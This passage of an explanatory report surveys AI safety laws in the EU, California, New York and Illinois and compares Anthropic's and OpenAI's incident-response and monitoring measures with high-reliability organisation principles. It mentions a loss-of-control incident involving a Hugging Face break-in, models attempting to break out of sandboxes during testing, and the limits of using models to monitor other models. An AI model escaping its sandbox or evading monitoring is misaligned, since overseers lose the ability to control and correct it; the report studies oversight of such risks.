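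These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the change took effect in July. Even once the duties apply, they will not usually cover mistakes like those of summer 2026, because the Act excludes testing and development before a system reaches the market.

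Separate rules already require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. It is less clear how they apply to a research model that a company never intends to release.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. CIO Dive explains that it requires developers to disclose how they manage risks. They must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, and alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. A loss of control counts as critical if it causes death or injury, so the Hugging Face break-in may not have qualified on that ground. The 15 days start at discovery, so a company with poor monitoring can find an incident seven months late and still meet the deadline.

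The California act protects employees responsible for managing such risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities or to people inside the company who can investigate. Large developers must give them an anonymous way to report. The act does not list outside researchers as recipients of protected reports, so it may not help much in a dispute like the one over the three employees OpenAI dismissed. The act does not require an independent audit, though large developers must disclose what part outside evaluators played. OpenAI's new assessments instead support a promise it made in the voluntary White House accord of September 2026.

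New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. An Illinois whistleblower law protects employees in any industry who report, in good faith, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Such laws can discourage retaliation and make companies disclose incidents, but they do not specify when an on-call engineer should stop a test. The developers' own rules still matter most for that decision.

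### Comparison with high-reliability organisations

The new measures cover parts of all five processes that Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld identified.

| Process | Closest measures in force | Missing or unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Searches of old records; attempts by OpenAI's models to break out of its sandboxes | Regular public figures on near misses |
| Reluctance to simplify | Anthropic's second investigation, which revised its first explanation | METR's findings on Anthropic; OpenAI's review of its own response |
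| Sensitivity to operations | Live monitoring of high-risk tests and training | Assurance that no work at OpenAI escapes monitoring |
| Commitment to resilience | Control Room; automatic blocking at Anthropic | Surprise drills, which neither company's August plan mentions |
| Deference to expertise | Authority for OpenAI's paged responders to end an experiment | Clear rules on who joins a response and who approves a restart |

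The companies have made the most progress on checks that software can carry out. Anthropic and OpenAI rely mainly on models to monitor other models, whereas an aircraft carrier relies on people who watch and listen. Models can cover far more activity than people could, but a monitoring model can make the same errors as the model it monitors.

The two companies have published much less about how their own staff perform. OpenAI reports how quickly a person began reviewing one alert in September, but that does not show whether responders usually reach the right decision. Planted test cases would let either company measure how often responders decide correctly.
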